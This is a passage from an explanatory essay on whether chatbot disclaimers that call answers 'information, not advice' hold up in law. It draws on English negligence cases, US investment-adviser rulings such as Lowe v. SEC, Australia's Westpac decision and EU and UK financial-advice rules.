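# When a disclaimer says information but users act on it as advice

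## What a disclaimer does, and what turns information into advice

The usual disclaimer on chatbots that take questions about health, law and money is a standing statement that their answers are information and not advice. Newsletter publishers, banks and surveyors used similar wording long before chatbots existed. They worried about breaking laws that, in many countries, let only licensed people give certain kinds of advice, and about having to pay for harm caused by careless advice. Users tend to want advice, though. Someone who asks whether to stop a medicine or accept a settlement usually wants help deciding.

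*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites consumer surveys and usage data which suggest that up to 20% of people who use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, regularly ask them for personal advice. The paper estimates that up to 10% of the world's population uses these models regularly. Together, the upper limits imply about 160 million people. Both figures date from 2025, and chatbots have gained users since. Neither figure separates health from law or money, so they give only a rough idea of how many people ask a chatbot questions that a doctor or lawyer would otherwise answer.

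### One question, three answers

Suppose a 74-year-old woman writes that she started a blood-pressure tablet last week, that her reading this morning was low, and that she feels dizzy when she stands up. She asks whether she should stop taking the tablet. A chatbot could reply with general facts, such as that dizziness is a common side effect of these drugs, particularly in the first weeks, and that some of them are dangerous to stop suddenly. It could recommend that anyone who feels dizzy on such a tablet speak to the prescriber before stopping. Or it could recommend that she, given her age and this morning's reading, skip tonight's dose and ring the surgery when it opens.

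General advice is a recommendation or opinion that does not take account of the recipient's circumstances, while personal advice takes account of them or appears to. The appearance matters with chatbots because a user who has typed in her age and blood pressure will naturally assume that the reply reflects them, even if the model would have written the same thing to anyone.

Facts can also act as a recommendation. If the chatbot tells the woman only that the dizziness usually passes, she will probably keep taking the tablet. If it tells her only that falls often break hips at her age, she may well stop. Both statements are general and true, and neither contains the word "should", but she asked a yes-or-no question and will read either one as the answer.

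It therefore helps to distinguish an answer's label (what the company calls it), its content (what it states or recommends, and to whom) and its de facto influence (how it affects what the user does). A company can label a personal recommendation "information", and a user can treat a list of side effects as an instruction. Luettgau and colleagues told participants in their trial to treat the chatbot's advice with caution, but about three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with it later reported following the advice.

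A label is only one of the things a developer can add to an answer or use to replace it. People call several of these things "disclaimers", though they serve different purposes.

| Term | Meaning | In the dizziness case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | A standing statement about the status of an answer | "This is information, not medical advice." |
| Caveat | A condition attached to a particular claim | "...unless it is a beta-blocker, which you should not stop suddenly." |
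| Hedge | Wording that tells the user how sure the model is of a claim | "The tablet is the likeliest cause, but dehydration is possible." |
| Referral | Telling the user to see a professional or an emergency service, with or without an answer | "Ring the surgery that prescribed it today." |
| Refusal | Declining to give the substance the user asked for | "I can't help with decisions about medicines." |

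Of these, only the disclaimer can appear unchanged under every answer, right or wrong. That makes it easy for a company to add, but the user learns nothing from it about the answer she is reading. From the caveat, she learns to check the name on the box. A hedge helps her only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its expressed confidence matches how often its claims are right. Referral and refusal often occur together, but a chatbot can answer fully and still refer her to a doctor, or refuse to answer without referring her to anyone.

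These devices should encourage appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is better than one's own judgment and not otherwise. People over-rely when they follow wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. If the chatbot wrongly tells the woman to stop the tablet and she stops, she has over-relied. If it rightly tells her to keep taking it and she ignores it because of the disclaimer, she has under-relied, and she may be no better off. A disclaimer that led people to discount every answer by the same amount would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

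### Why the law separates information from advice

Anyone can write that blood-pressure tablets can cause dizziness without a licence, and in most circumstances the writer does not have to compensate a stranger who acts on it. Fitzgerald's *Liability in Negligence for Statement* (1965) quotes Lord Devlin, one of the judges in the leading English case on careless statements, as accepting that people owe a duty to be honest in what they say but no general duty to be careful. Two reasons for the rule are freedom of speech and access to knowledge. If people who write medical handbooks or tax guides had to answer for every reader's decision, fewer would write them, and readers who cannot afford a professional would lose the most.

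Judges have also worried about the number of possible claims. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Estates Gazette's report of *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)* shows that the phrase was still used in argument about English mortgage valuations half a century later. Lord Denning's example was a marine hydrographer whose careless chart leads to the loss of a ship. Fitzgerald pointed out that if the hydrographer were liable, he would have to disclaim responsibility, which would put off customers, or buy a large insurance policy.

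The opposing concern is for people who cannot check what an expert tells them. A patient cannot test a diagnosis by reading it carefully, so she has to rely on who gave it, and the harm may be done before she learns it was wrong. Lord Pearce, who sat with Lord Devlin, thought the reach of the duty of care depends in the end on "the demands of society for protection from the carelessness of others". Licensing protects people before anyone gives advice. Doing, without a license, work that the law reserves to licensed professionals is unauthorized practice, and presenting oneself as such a professional is holding out. Each profession has its own rules on where the reserved work begins. Negligence law applies afterwards, when someone has relied on a careless statement and suffered a loss as a result, and two English cases show how far a disclaimer can defeat a negligence claim.

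### A bank's notice: *Hedley Byrne v Heller*

In August 1958 an advertising agency, Hedley Byrne, was booking advertisements for a manufacturer called Easipower. If Easipower failed to pay, the agency would owe the money itself, an amount it estimated at £8,000 to £9,000. It asked its own bank for a credit reference, and that bank telephoned Easipower's bank, Heller and Partners. Lipman Heller, a director, dictated a minute of the call, which Campbell reproduces in *The Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller*. The caller wanted to know "in confidence and without responsibility on our part" whether Easipower was good for the amount. Heller replied that the company was "considered good for its normal business engagements". He charged nothing for the reply. Easipower was £53,865 overdrawn at the time. It soon went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000.

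The trial judge thought that Heller had been careless but dismissed the claim, because the law then recognized no duty of care for statements made outside a contract or a relationship of trust, such as that between trustee and beneficiary. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, changed the law. Lord Reid said that a duty of care arises when the person asking plainly trusts the other to take care, that trust is reasonable, and the other knows or ought to know of it. He applied the test to "information or advice" without distinguishing between them, so what either party calls the reply does not settle whether a duty exists. Lord Pearce excluded casual social conversation and added that the form of the question and of the answer was very important.

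The agency still lost, because all the judges held that the words "without responsibility" had prevented any duty from arising. Lord Reid reasoned that a person who knows that someone is relying on him has three options. He can decline to answer, or he can answer while clearly stating that he accepts no responsibility or that he has not given the matter the thought a careful answer would need. If he simply answers, he must be taken to have accepted some responsibility for answering carefully. A chatbot developer has much the same choice between a refusal, an answer with a disclaimer and a plain answer.

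The trial judge's less well-known complaint was that Heller had failed to make plain that he meant the reference to be a very guarded one. The reply had a disclaimer, which settled who would bear the loss, but lacked an adequate hedge, which might have led the agency to cancel its bookings. When the agency's bank confirmed the reply in writing three days later, its letter omitted the word "normal" from the phrase about business engagements but kept the disclaimer of responsibility, which now protected that bank. Campbell argues that Heller was not careless. The Lords never decided the point because the disclaimer made it unnecessary.

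A speaker who is not in the business of giving advice may not need a disclaimer. In 1970 the Privy Council heard an Australian appeal about an insurance company that had answered a question about an investment. According to vLex's report of *Mutual Life and Citizens' Assurance Company Ltd v Evatt*, the majority held that the company owed only an honest answer, because its business did not include investment advice and it had not claimed the skill to give any. Lord Reid and Lord Morris, who had both been judges in *Hedley Byrne*, dissented. Under the majority's approach, the duty a chatbot's maker owes users would depend largely on whether it presents the chatbot as competent in medicine or law.

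### A surveyor's notice: *Smith v Eric S Bush*

The surveyors in *Smith v Eric S Bush*, a House of Lords case reported in 1990, had a far more prominent notice than Heller's, and they lost. Jean Smith wanted to buy a modest house in Norwich with a loan from the Abbey National, a building society. She paid the society £36.89 for the valuation that the law required it to obtain, and signed a form stating that the surveyor accepted no responsibility to her. The surveyor noticed that the first-floor chimney breasts had been removed, but he did not check what was holding up the chimneys. He valued the house at £16,500 and reported that it needed no essential repairs. The society sent her a copy of his report, which repeated the disclaimer in red lettering, and a letter advising her to obtain independent professional advice. She bought the house for £18,000 without a survey of her own. Eighteen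 months later, bricks fell through the roof into the main bedroom. The trial judge awarded her a little under £4,400.

The Lords heard her case together with that of Mr and Mrs Harris, young first-time buyers in Kidderminster who had not even seen a report. Their local council lent them the money but kept its valuation confidential. On the application form, it disclaimed all responsibility and advised them to hire their own surveyor. They took the council's offer to lend £8,505 as a sign that the house was worth at least that much, and paid £9,000 for it. The house was unstable, and one builder quoted £13,000 to make it safe. Nobody had advised the Harrises about the condition of the house, but the loan offer influenced them, as the valuer could have predicted.

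Surveyors could predict that buyers would rely on the lender's valuation. Estates Gazette reports evidence that about 90% of buyers did so and that surveyors knew this. In an earlier case, a judge had found, largely on evidence from the Abbey National's own chief surveyor, that fewer than 15% of buyers commissioned an independent survey. Buyers trusted the building society and reasoned that a valuation good enough for the lender was good enough for them. Lord Griffiths thought that the surveyor's knowledge of this reliance, and the fact that the buyer's fee paid for the work, brought surveyor and buyer close enough for a duty of care. He thought it unrealistic to ask whether the surveyor had volunteered for the responsibility, since any surveyor would have said no if asked.

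The remaining question was the legal effect of the red lettering. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which Parliament passed after *Hedley Byrne*, a business can exclude liability for financial loss through negligence only so far as it can prove that the exclusion is reasonable. In the Harris case the Court of Appeal had held that the Act did not apply to a disclaimer that prevents the duty from arising, as in *Hedley Byrne*, because there is then no liability to exclude. The Lords rejected this. They held that a judge must first ask whether there would have been a duty without the notice, and then whether it is fair to let the defendant rely on it. Lord Templeman observed that otherwise anyone could opt out of the Act by declining to be answerable.

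Lord Griffiths listed four factors that a judge should always weigh, and all of them went against the surveyors. The parties did not have equal bargaining power, since Mrs Smith had no effective means of objecting to the notice. She could have obtained advice elsewhere only by paying a second time for much the same service, which many buyers at the bottom of the market could not afford. The task was not difficult, since it required only a careful visual inspection. The surveyors could also insure against the loss and spread the cost across all their customers, whereas a single buyer might end up with a worthless house and a debt.

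By then the Abbey National had begun to offer buyers a choice between a valuation without liability and a report with liability. The barrister for Mrs Smith's surveyors agreed that the report involved no extra work for the valuer. The report cost £100 more on a house worth £20,000, and few buyers chose it.

Lord Griffiths left open whether the decision would apply to industrial property, large blocks of flats and very expensive houses, where one would expect a prudent buyer to pay for a survey. In a later valuation case, also reported by Estates Gazette, the court contrasted commercial parties, who can look after themselves, with the ordinary householder, who needs the Act. A well-drafted disclaimer can still defeat a business's claim. The law firm Allen & Overy, in *Contractual Terms Exclude Liability for Negligent Advice*, describes the *Crestsign* case, in which the judge found that a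 customer could reasonably rely on a banker's skill and judgment. The banks escaped liability because their terms defined the relationship as one in which they gave no advice. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Lords' refusal to let the council in the Harris case use its own wording to prevent a duty from arising.

The answers to Lord Griffiths's four questions would not all favour the same side in a chatbot case. Users cannot negotiate the terms, and many ask the chatbot because they have no access to a professional. The developer can spread losses over many customers, and it may know as much from its usage records about users' reliance as the surveyors knew about house buyers' reliance. In the developer's favour, judging a symptom from a typed description is much harder than inspecting a chimney, and many users pay nothing.

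If the woman with the blood-pressure tablet were physically hurt, an English court would not reach those questions. Under the 1977 Act, a business cannot use a notice, however reasonable, to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and the same rule now protects consumers under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. She would still have to prove that the developer owed her a duty, that it was careless, and that the answer led to her injury.

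## Investment newsletters in the United States: Lowe v. SEC

Unlike the negligence law in the two English cases, American securities law applies before anyone has lost money. With some exceptions, an "investment adviser" must register with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before giving any advice, and the SEC can revoke that registration. A publisher does not have to register, so it matters who counts as a publisher. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), about a man with several criminal convictions who sold investment newsletters.

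### What Lowe published

Christopher Lowe was the president and main shareholder of a company that was registered with the SEC from 1974 to 1981. During those years he was convicted of misappropriating a client's funds, advising without filing an application that New York required, tampering with evidence to cover up a fraud on a client, and stealing from a bank. According to the Justice Department's brief in Lowe v. SEC, the tampering conviction involved a client who wanted $10,000 back. Lowe gave him at least five cheques, all of which bounced. When New York prosecuted, Lowe offered a copy of a $10 money order, altered to read $10,000, as proof of payment.

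In May 1981 the SEC revoked the company's registration and barred Lowe from working with any investment adviser. Lowe said that by then he only published newsletters. The SEC replied that he could still return to other advisory work, and that even publishing gave him opportunities for "dishonesty and self-dealing".

Lowe kept publishing after the SEC's order. His main newsletter had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers and combined market commentary with recommendations to buy, sell or hold particular stocks and bullion. He advertised it as twice-monthly, but only eight issues appeared in the next 15 months. Subscribers could also call a "telephone hotline" for current information. He offered a weekly chart service for $900 a year, which attracted about 40 subscribers but never produced an issue.

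The SEC sued for permanent injunctions to stop distribution of the publications and to enforce its 1981 order. It did not claim that anything in the newsletters was false or misleading, and it had no evidence that Lowe had traded in the securities he discussed. The trial judge let him publish but forbade him to give subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. An appeals court reversed that decision, reasoning that stopping Lowe from selling his views on particular securities was no different from stopping a disbarred lawyer from selling legal advice. All eight participating Supreme Court justices disagreed with the appeals court, but they split five to three on the reason.

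### The publisher's exclusion

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them, "either directly or through publications or writings". The definition also covers anyone who, for compensation and as part of a regular business, issues analyses or reports about securities. Lowe's newsletters fit this definition, but the Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide newspaper, news magazine or business or financial publication" if it is "of general and regular circulation". The exclusion still had this wording in the U.S. Code in November 2025.

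Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, read the exclusion broadly. Shortly before Congress passed the Act, the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled against censorship and licensing of the press in two cases, and he assumed that Congress had meant to respect those rulings. The 1940 hearings had also dealt mostly with advice as a personal service. One investment counsellor told senators that his firm's work was "tailor-made". Without judgment of each client's circumstances, he said, it would be selling only what people could buy "in almost any bookstore".

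Stevens therefore asked first whether the advice was impersonal. A newsletter publisher can recommend buying a particular stock, but cannot offer advice "attuned to any specific portfolio or to any client's particular needs". The publisher is presumed to fall within the exclusion as long as its communications with subscribers "remain entirely impersonal" and do not develop into the relationship of trust that an adviser has with a client. In a footnote, Stevens noted that the SEC had not shown that Lowe had authority over subscribers' funds, made decisions for their accounts, or had "individualized, investment-related interactions" with them.

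Justice Stevens took "bona fide" to mean genuine. A genuine publication contains disinterested commentary rather than promotion of a stock for the promoter's own ends. Lowe's convictions did not matter because the words describe the publication, not its publisher. Private communications made to look like a newspaper would not qualify.

The last condition, general and regular circulation, excludes a tipster who sends a bulletin whenever a share starts to move. Stevens found that Lowe met it even though his issues came late, because he offered the newsletters to the general public and did not time them to market events.

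Stevens considered what the newsletters contained and who received them, not what Lowe called them. The hotline was the closest thing in the case to a chatbot, but the Court did not rule on it because Lowe did not contest the order barring him from giving personalized advice by telephone.

### Justice White's test

Justice White, writing for the other three, thought that the majority had misread the Act. He argued that if the Act excluded every impersonal publication, the words "through publications or writings" in the definition would cover almost nothing. In the Act's first year, 165 of about 750 registered firms reported that they sold only uniform publications. White also worried about scalping, in which a publisher buys a share, recommends it to readers and sells once their buying has raised the price. Under the majority's reading, the Act's rules against fraud did not apply to such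 publishers, though Stevens answered that other fraud laws still could.

White therefore had to decide whether the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech allowed the SEC to stop Lowe from publishing, a question the majority had avoided. The government can license professions that work almost entirely through words, such as law, but it cannot license the press. White treated someone as practising a profession if that person takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and "purports" to judge what suits the client's needs and circumstances. Without that connection, a licensing rule restricts speech and has to meet a much stricter standard. He would have held only that the government may not stop unregistered people from publishing impersonal advice. It could still apply the Act's fraud and reporting rules to them.

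Only three justices supported the test White proposed, so it does not bind other courts, but free-speech challenges to lawyer licensing raise the same problem. White's test differs from the majority's in a way that matters for disclaimers, because whether a speaker "purports" to exercise judgment for someone depends partly on how he describes what he is doing.

### Software that buyers were told to obey: *CFTC v. Vartuli*

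A software seller tried to use *Lowe* as a defence in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2000. Vartuli's company, AVCO, sold several versions of a trading system called Recurrence for between $1,500 and $4,500. Customers fed live prices for Swiss franc futures into the program, and it displayed instructions to buy or sell. Advertisements told them to "follow the signals with no second-guessing" and claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704, without mentioning that the figure came from a simulation. Trading on the signals produced substantial losses.

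The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, requires a prominent disclaimer wherever a seller presents simulated results. AVCO left the disclaimer out of its advertisements and put it on the order form, on a different page from the claims. It introduced the disclaimer by saying that its numbers were "Real Time Data" but that the CFTC required the wording on all market literature. The judges thought AVCO had plainly designed this introduction to make readers treat the warning as a formality.

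*Lowe* did not protect AVCO, because the futures statute has a narrower exclusion. It covers publishers only if trading advice is "solely incidental" to their business, and advice was AVCO's main business. AVCO also did not distribute the signals regularly, since the program produced them only when the market met certain conditions. The judges did doubt that the advice was personal, because AVCO had not learned about each customer's needs, resources and sophistication and tailored its advice to them.

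Vartuli also argued that a duty to register would violate the First Amendment. Two of the three judges rejected this because of the way AVCO had told customers to use the program's words. It had sold the signals to produce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". A customer who obeyed every signal was merely a link between the program and the broker, and the judges saw no constitutional difference between that arrangement and a program that placed the trades itself. (The third judge agreed with the outcome but thought the constitutional discussion unnecessary.)

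The ruling is narrow. Some buyers doubtless used Recurrence only as a source of information, and the Second Circuit accepted that the same signals might well be protected speech for them. It sent the injunction back so that the trial judge could limit it to automatic trading systems. It also warned against applying its reasoning to every instruction, since doctors and army officers give instructions too. The judges relied mainly on AVCO's marketing and gave little attention to what customers did. AVCO had argued at trial that the regulator's evidence came from people who had not followed the system.

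### A chatbot that knows a user's age, savings and debts

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has $60,000 in savings and owes $9,000 on credit cards, and asks what to do. The chatbot recommends that he pay off the cards, keep six months' spending in the bank and, since he hopes to retire at 65, put the rest into a particular bond fund.

Only the third recommendation concerns securities, so the first two fall outside the Act. If he pays for the chatbot, the developer probably receives compensation for the advice, but this is less clear if he uses a free version. It is also uncertain whether a company is in "the business of advising others" about securities when most of its users ask about other things. That would be easier to establish if the company built and marketed a feature for personal finance.

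If the definition does apply, the developer needs the publisher's exclusion, and the biggest obstacle is the requirement that advice be impersonal. The bond-fund recommendation depends on the man's age and plans, so it is hard to call "entirely impersonal". A list of bond funds that the chatbot would give to anyone is impersonal. It is less clear whether a reply is impersonal when he types in his details and the chatbot ignores them. Stevens left a similar question open when the SEC pointed out that advisers sometimes send several clients the same untailored newsletter.

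*Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) compares Anthropic and OpenAI tools that can read a user's bank accounts, so typed details are no longer the only source of personal information. A reply that draws on someone's bank records is not impersonal in any ordinary sense. Reading an account is still different from controlling the money in it, and such control was one of the things missing in *Lowe*.

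The other conditions give less certain results. A developer is disinterested if it has no stake in the bond fund, but not if it takes a commission for recommending it. A reply that only one person sees looks more like a letter than a genuine publication. The service is general because anyone can sign up for the chatbot, but no single answer circulates. Timing is a problem too. An alert sent when a price falls resembles the Recurrence signals, while an answer arrives whenever the user asks.

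Under White's test, it matters that the man has told the chatbot about his circumstances and that a reply beginning "in your position" purports to judge what is best for him. A notice that the chatbot does not give financial advice is some evidence against treating the reply as advice, but it is weak if a tailored recommendation follows. No judge in either case had to consider whether a company can take someone's affairs "personally in hand" when none of its staff has read the conversation.

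A developer's best argument for being a publisher starts with the fact that nobody at the company knows the man exists. The company offers everyone the same program, just as a publisher sells everyone the same workbook, which is still a book even if it sends 58-year-olds with card debt to one page and 30-year-olds without it to another. The *Vartuli* judges reasoned similarly when they asked what the defendants had learned about their customers. The man also keeps control of his money and can ignore the answer. Requiring the company to register before answering him would be the kind of advance restriction on speech that worried all the justices in *Lowe*.

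The best argument for calling the developer an adviser is that the man gets what an adviser's client gets. Stevens's test was whether advice is attuned to the client's concerns, "whether by written or verbal communication", and it doesn't require a human to have composed the advice. Unlike a workbook, which is finished before any reader opens it, a chatbot's reply comes after the man has explained his situation, and it can include a question about his pension before any recommendation. That is close to the judgment of circumstances that the counsellor said in 1940 no bookstore could sell.

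The second argument fits the exclusion better when the developer's tool makes a tailored recommendation of a particular security. The developer has more room to dispute whether it receives compensation, whether it is in the business of giving such advice, and whether the First Amendment permits the requirement. American lawyers have to work from an exclusion that Congress wrote for newspapers, whereas Australia and the European Union define personal advice in legislation.

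### What US authorities said in 2025 and 2026

A limited search found no ruling on whether a general-purpose chatbot is an investment adviser. The search did not cover court decisions or notices from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, so a ruling may exist.

The SEC statements it did turn up mostly concern regulated firms that use AI. In August 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, announced an AI task force to "remove barriers to progress", according to Cohen Milstein's *Two administrations, two divergent approaches in regulating investment advisors' AI use*. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, came closest to the question in a speech on 3 February 2026. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports his view that worries about liability were slowing the industry's adoption of AI but "should not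 be insurmountable". Mondaq's *SEC director encourages AI innovation and industry dialogue* lists "Would it require registration as an investment adviser?" among the regulatory questions he thought a model might raise. He did not answer it, and he seems to have had in mind models that funds and advisers use. By October he was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

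In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed Atkins on how the SEC views investment advice and brokerage through AI agents, which can place trades as well as recommend them. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concern about "the accountability of AI developers". Such agents are closer to Recurrence than a chatbot is, because the customer may make no decision about individual trades.

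Human advisers have an interest in whether the Act covers chatbot developers. In *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* (Cohen, 2026), the president of Osaic, a wealth-management firm, says there is "no way" she would give her bank details to an "unregulated AI tool". If a chatbot's developer meets the Act's definition of an adviser, "unregulated" is wrong, because the Act's ban on fraud applies even to unregistered advisers.

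## General advice warnings in Australia, and Britain's new category between guidance and advice

American lawyers have to consider how closely a chatbot resembles a newspaper, but Australian law starts from the person who receives the advice. If she might reasonably expect the adviser to have considered her circumstances, the advice is personal, even if the adviser did not consider them. Anyone who gives only general advice must say so in a warning. In 2021, Australia's highest court had to decide how much weight to give such a warning when the rest of the conversation contradicts it.

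### Westpac's phone calls

Most Australian workers save for retirement in superannuation accounts, and people who change jobs can end up with several. Two subsidiaries of the bank Westpac ran superannuation funds under the BT brand and wanted members to move money from other accounts into their BT ones. Westpac wrote to members, offered to search for their other accounts, and then telephoned them. The campaign brought in almost A$650 million between January 2013 and September 2016. *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2021), a High Court of Australia case, concerned calls to 14 of these members.

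Each call began with a warning. In one, the caller told a member that the discussion would be "general in nature" and "won't take into account your personal financial needs", then asked why the member wanted to combine their super accounts. The member mentioned fees and convenience, and the caller replied that these were "the two main reasons our clients do like to bring their supers together". The judges called this "social proofing", or reassuring someone that other people want the same thing. The caller offered to arrange the transfer during the call and asked only for a tax file number. Nobody mentioned that leaving the old fund might trigger a fee or end the member's insurance.

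The two companies had licences for general advice only. An adviser who gives personal advice to an ordinary customer must set it out in a written Statement of Advice, act in the customer's best interests and put those interests ahead of their own. For general advice, the main requirement is a warning that the adviser has not taken account of the customer's objectives, financial situation or needs, and that the customer should therefore consider whether the advice is appropriate. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the regulator that brought the case, allows a shorter version for spoken advice. ASIC did not claim that Westpac's warning broke these rules, so the judges were considering a disclaimer that met the legal requirements.

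Under section 766B(3) of the Corporations Act, advice about a financial product is personal if the adviser has considered at least one of the client's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person "might expect" the adviser to have done so. Both sides accepted that the callers had not considered any of these, so the only question was what a reasonable member might have expected.

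### Why the warning failed

The trial judge thought the calls contained only general advice. She gave weight to the warning, the absence of a fee, and how little the callers seemed to know about each member's finances. An appeals court disagreed, and Westpac took the case to the High Court.

There, Westpac argued that "considered" means actively weighing someone's circumstances. It said a reasonable member would know that the caller could not have weighed whether a transfer would save fees, because the caller did not know what the other fund charged. It also argued that almost everyone wants lower fees, so a recommendation that reflects this wish is not about anyone in particular.

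All five judges rejected these arguments. They held that "considered" means only "took account of", and that an objective can be personal even if most people share it. Parliament had added the words "one or more of" to the bill so that an adviser could not avoid the stricter duties by leaving out part of a client's situation. Justice Gordon, who wrote the longer judgment, noted that "might expect" is easier to satisfy than "would expect", so ASIC had to show only a reasonable possibility rather than a probability.

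The other four judges held that the warning did not change the kind of recommendation the callers made or what members would expect of it. Immediately after giving the warning, the callers began finding out what each member wanted. They then presented the transfer as a "no brainer" that would achieve it. The judges wrote that Westpac "can hardly complain that it succeeded", since its marketing was likely to make members think the recommendation suited them.

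Justice Gordon noted that the callers gave the warning once, at the start, then asked about personal objectives, and never encouraged members to get personal advice before deciding. She also agreed with an appeal judge that a reasonable person is more likely to expect an adviser to have considered their circumstances if the adviser urges them to act. According to ASIC (2021), the ruling confirmed that the companies had breached their duties to act in clients' best interests and to act efficiently, honestly and fairly.

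Under her reasoning, a better-placed warning could count for more. A specific caveat, such as "Check first whether your old fund includes insurance", would probably have helped members more than any general warning, because it would have told them what could go wrong and how to check.

The Australian definition covers advice given "by electronic means", so it could cover what a chatbot tells the 58-year-old man who asked about his $60,000. If the chatbot asks when he hopes to retire and then recommends a particular bond fund, it follows much the same sequence as Westpac's callers did. He might reasonably expect the recommendation to reflect his answer, whether or not it does.

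The judges also relied on facts that would be missing from his case. Westpac was already the trustee of the members' savings and charged them annual fees, whereas a chatbot's developer usually holds none of a user's money. The Act covers only recommendations or opinions that the provider intends to influence a decision about a financial product, or that a person could reasonably regard as having that purpose. Westpac conceded in the High Court that this requirement was met, but a developer might not.

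### What customers make of the warning

ASIC had already asked the public about the warning in research for *Financial advice* (2019). Whereto Research, the firm that did the work for ASIC, held four group discussions and 34 interviews between March and May 2018, and surveyed 2,545 adults online. The firm deliberately recruited many people who had recently received, postponed or planned financial advice, then weighted the results to match the population.

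Survey participants read about two phone calls. In one, they have inherited A$35,000 and ring their bank, where an employee called Kai reads out the general advice warning. They tell him that they overspend and have credit card debt, and ask for an account that will stop them spending the money. Kai replies that the bank usually recommends term deposits to customers who want to invest a lump sum for a set period. In the other call, a superannuation adviser called Emma asks about their age, income, balance and attitude to risk, then recommends moving to a higher-growth option. ASIC classed Kai's advice as general and Emma's as personal.

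| Participants' answer | Kai's call (general advice) | Emma's call (personal advice) |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | 53% | 34% |
| Personal advice | 14% | 19% |
| Both | 24% | 33% |
| Neither | 3% | 3% |
| Not sure | 6% | 10% |

Only about half the participants recognized general advice, even though they had just read the warning. Far fewer recognized personal advice, perhaps partly because Emma gave it by phone and people in the interviews associated phone calls with general advice.

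Whereto also asked what responsibilities Kai had. Some 38% thought he had to consider their financial circumstances, 31% thought he had to consider their financial goals, and 38% thought he had to act in their best interests. ASIC counted all three answers as wrong. Only 7% chose only the correct answer, which was that he had to help them understand the limits of the advice.

These figures don't measure the warning's effect, because no group read about Kai's call without the warning. A person could also think that Kai should consider her finances without believing that he had.

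ASIC's classification of the call is open to question after *Westpac*. The customer told Kai what she wanted to achieve, and he responded with a type of account. A reasonable person might well expect him to have considered her aim, so some of the 38% may have been closer to the law than ASIC was. However, Kai did not draw out her aims or press her to decide, so a judge could still agree with ASIC.

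The interviews give a better idea of why people disregard the warning. Some missed it. Others assumed an adviser would mention any problem, trusted the adviser not to leave them worse off, or followed the advice because it seemed sensible. Some thought companies used the warning only to protect themselves, and one woman said, "Disclaimers are thrown everywhere on everything."

People were also more likely to regard advice as personal once the customer had shared something about herself, even if the adviser never referred to it. For some participants, any personal detail was enough. Chatbot users who explain their situation before asking a question may also regard the answer as personal advice.

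Two official inquiries had recommended renaming "general advice", partly because the word "advice" may lead people to expect something suited to them. Research participants understood the term better when researchers presented it alongside "personal advice". ASIC later reported research suggesting that the warning could state that the provider does not have to act in the customer's best interests. Customers would learn more from that than from being told the advice is "general".

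### "Presented as suitable" in the European Union

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, investment advice is a personal recommendation about buying, selling or holding a financial instrument, such as a share or a fund. The adviser must either base the recommendation on the client's circumstances or present it as suitable for her. The recommendation must also concern a particular instrument, go to someone in her capacity as an investor (or an investor's agent), and not be addressed solely to the public.

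ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) explains how the EU's securities regulator expects national authorities to apply this definition. A firm can present a fund as suitable without using the word "suitable", even if the fund is not suitable. Marking one fund on a list with "people like you tend to buy this product" can be enough. Westpac's callers did much the same when they told members what other clients wanted.

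In a 2010 document republished by Malta's financial regulator, MFSA (2019), ESMA's predecessor, CESR, accepted that disclaimers could be useful, for example when a firm that has advised a client in the past now sends her only information. But if a firm told a client that a product met her needs, CESR thought a disclaimer denying it was advice would probably make no difference. ESMA kept this passage in 2023 and added more firmly that, if the other tests are met, a firm's disclaimers "cannot prevent this qualification", meaning the service still counts as advice.

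In a response to CESR, the trade bodies AFME and FOA agreed that a disclaimer should not settle the question, but argued that the more clearly a firm explains that it has not considered anyone's circumstances, the stronger the presumption should be that its advice is generic. That is reasonable when the content really is generic, but it does not help a firm whose disclaimer contradicts what it has just told the client.

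ESMA also dealt with a problem that *Lowe v. SEC* left unresolved. If a client could reasonably expect a firm to use the details it has collected about her, the firm cannot avoid making a personal recommendation by ignoring them or by stating in the client agreement that it will not use them. On this approach, a chatbot that ignores the man's age and savings can still give him personal advice.

ESMA's guidance is not binding, but it expressly covers automated systems. If the chatbot recommended bonds over shares, that would normally be generic advice, which falls outside the definition of investment advice. Naming a particular bond fund could meet the definition. EU law generally requires a licence only for investment advice provided "on a professional basis", so the developer could still argue that it does not need one because it does not provide advice on that basis.

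### How targeted support works

A firm can avoid these rules by telling its customers less, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) thinks many firms do. The FCA's *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025) estimates that the markets for advice and guidance leave about 23 million people without enough help. Only 9% of adults received regulated advice on investments, pension saving or retirement planning in the year to May 2024. Free guidance exists, but firms avoid making it specific in case it counts as advice. Among investors aged 18 to 34, 45% used social media to research investments.

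The FCA's answer is "targeted support", a new regulated activity that lets authorized firms make suggestions designed for groups of similar customers. The FCA made the final rules in February 2026, and they took effect on 6 April. It estimates that firms could offer the service to at least 18 million people within a decade.

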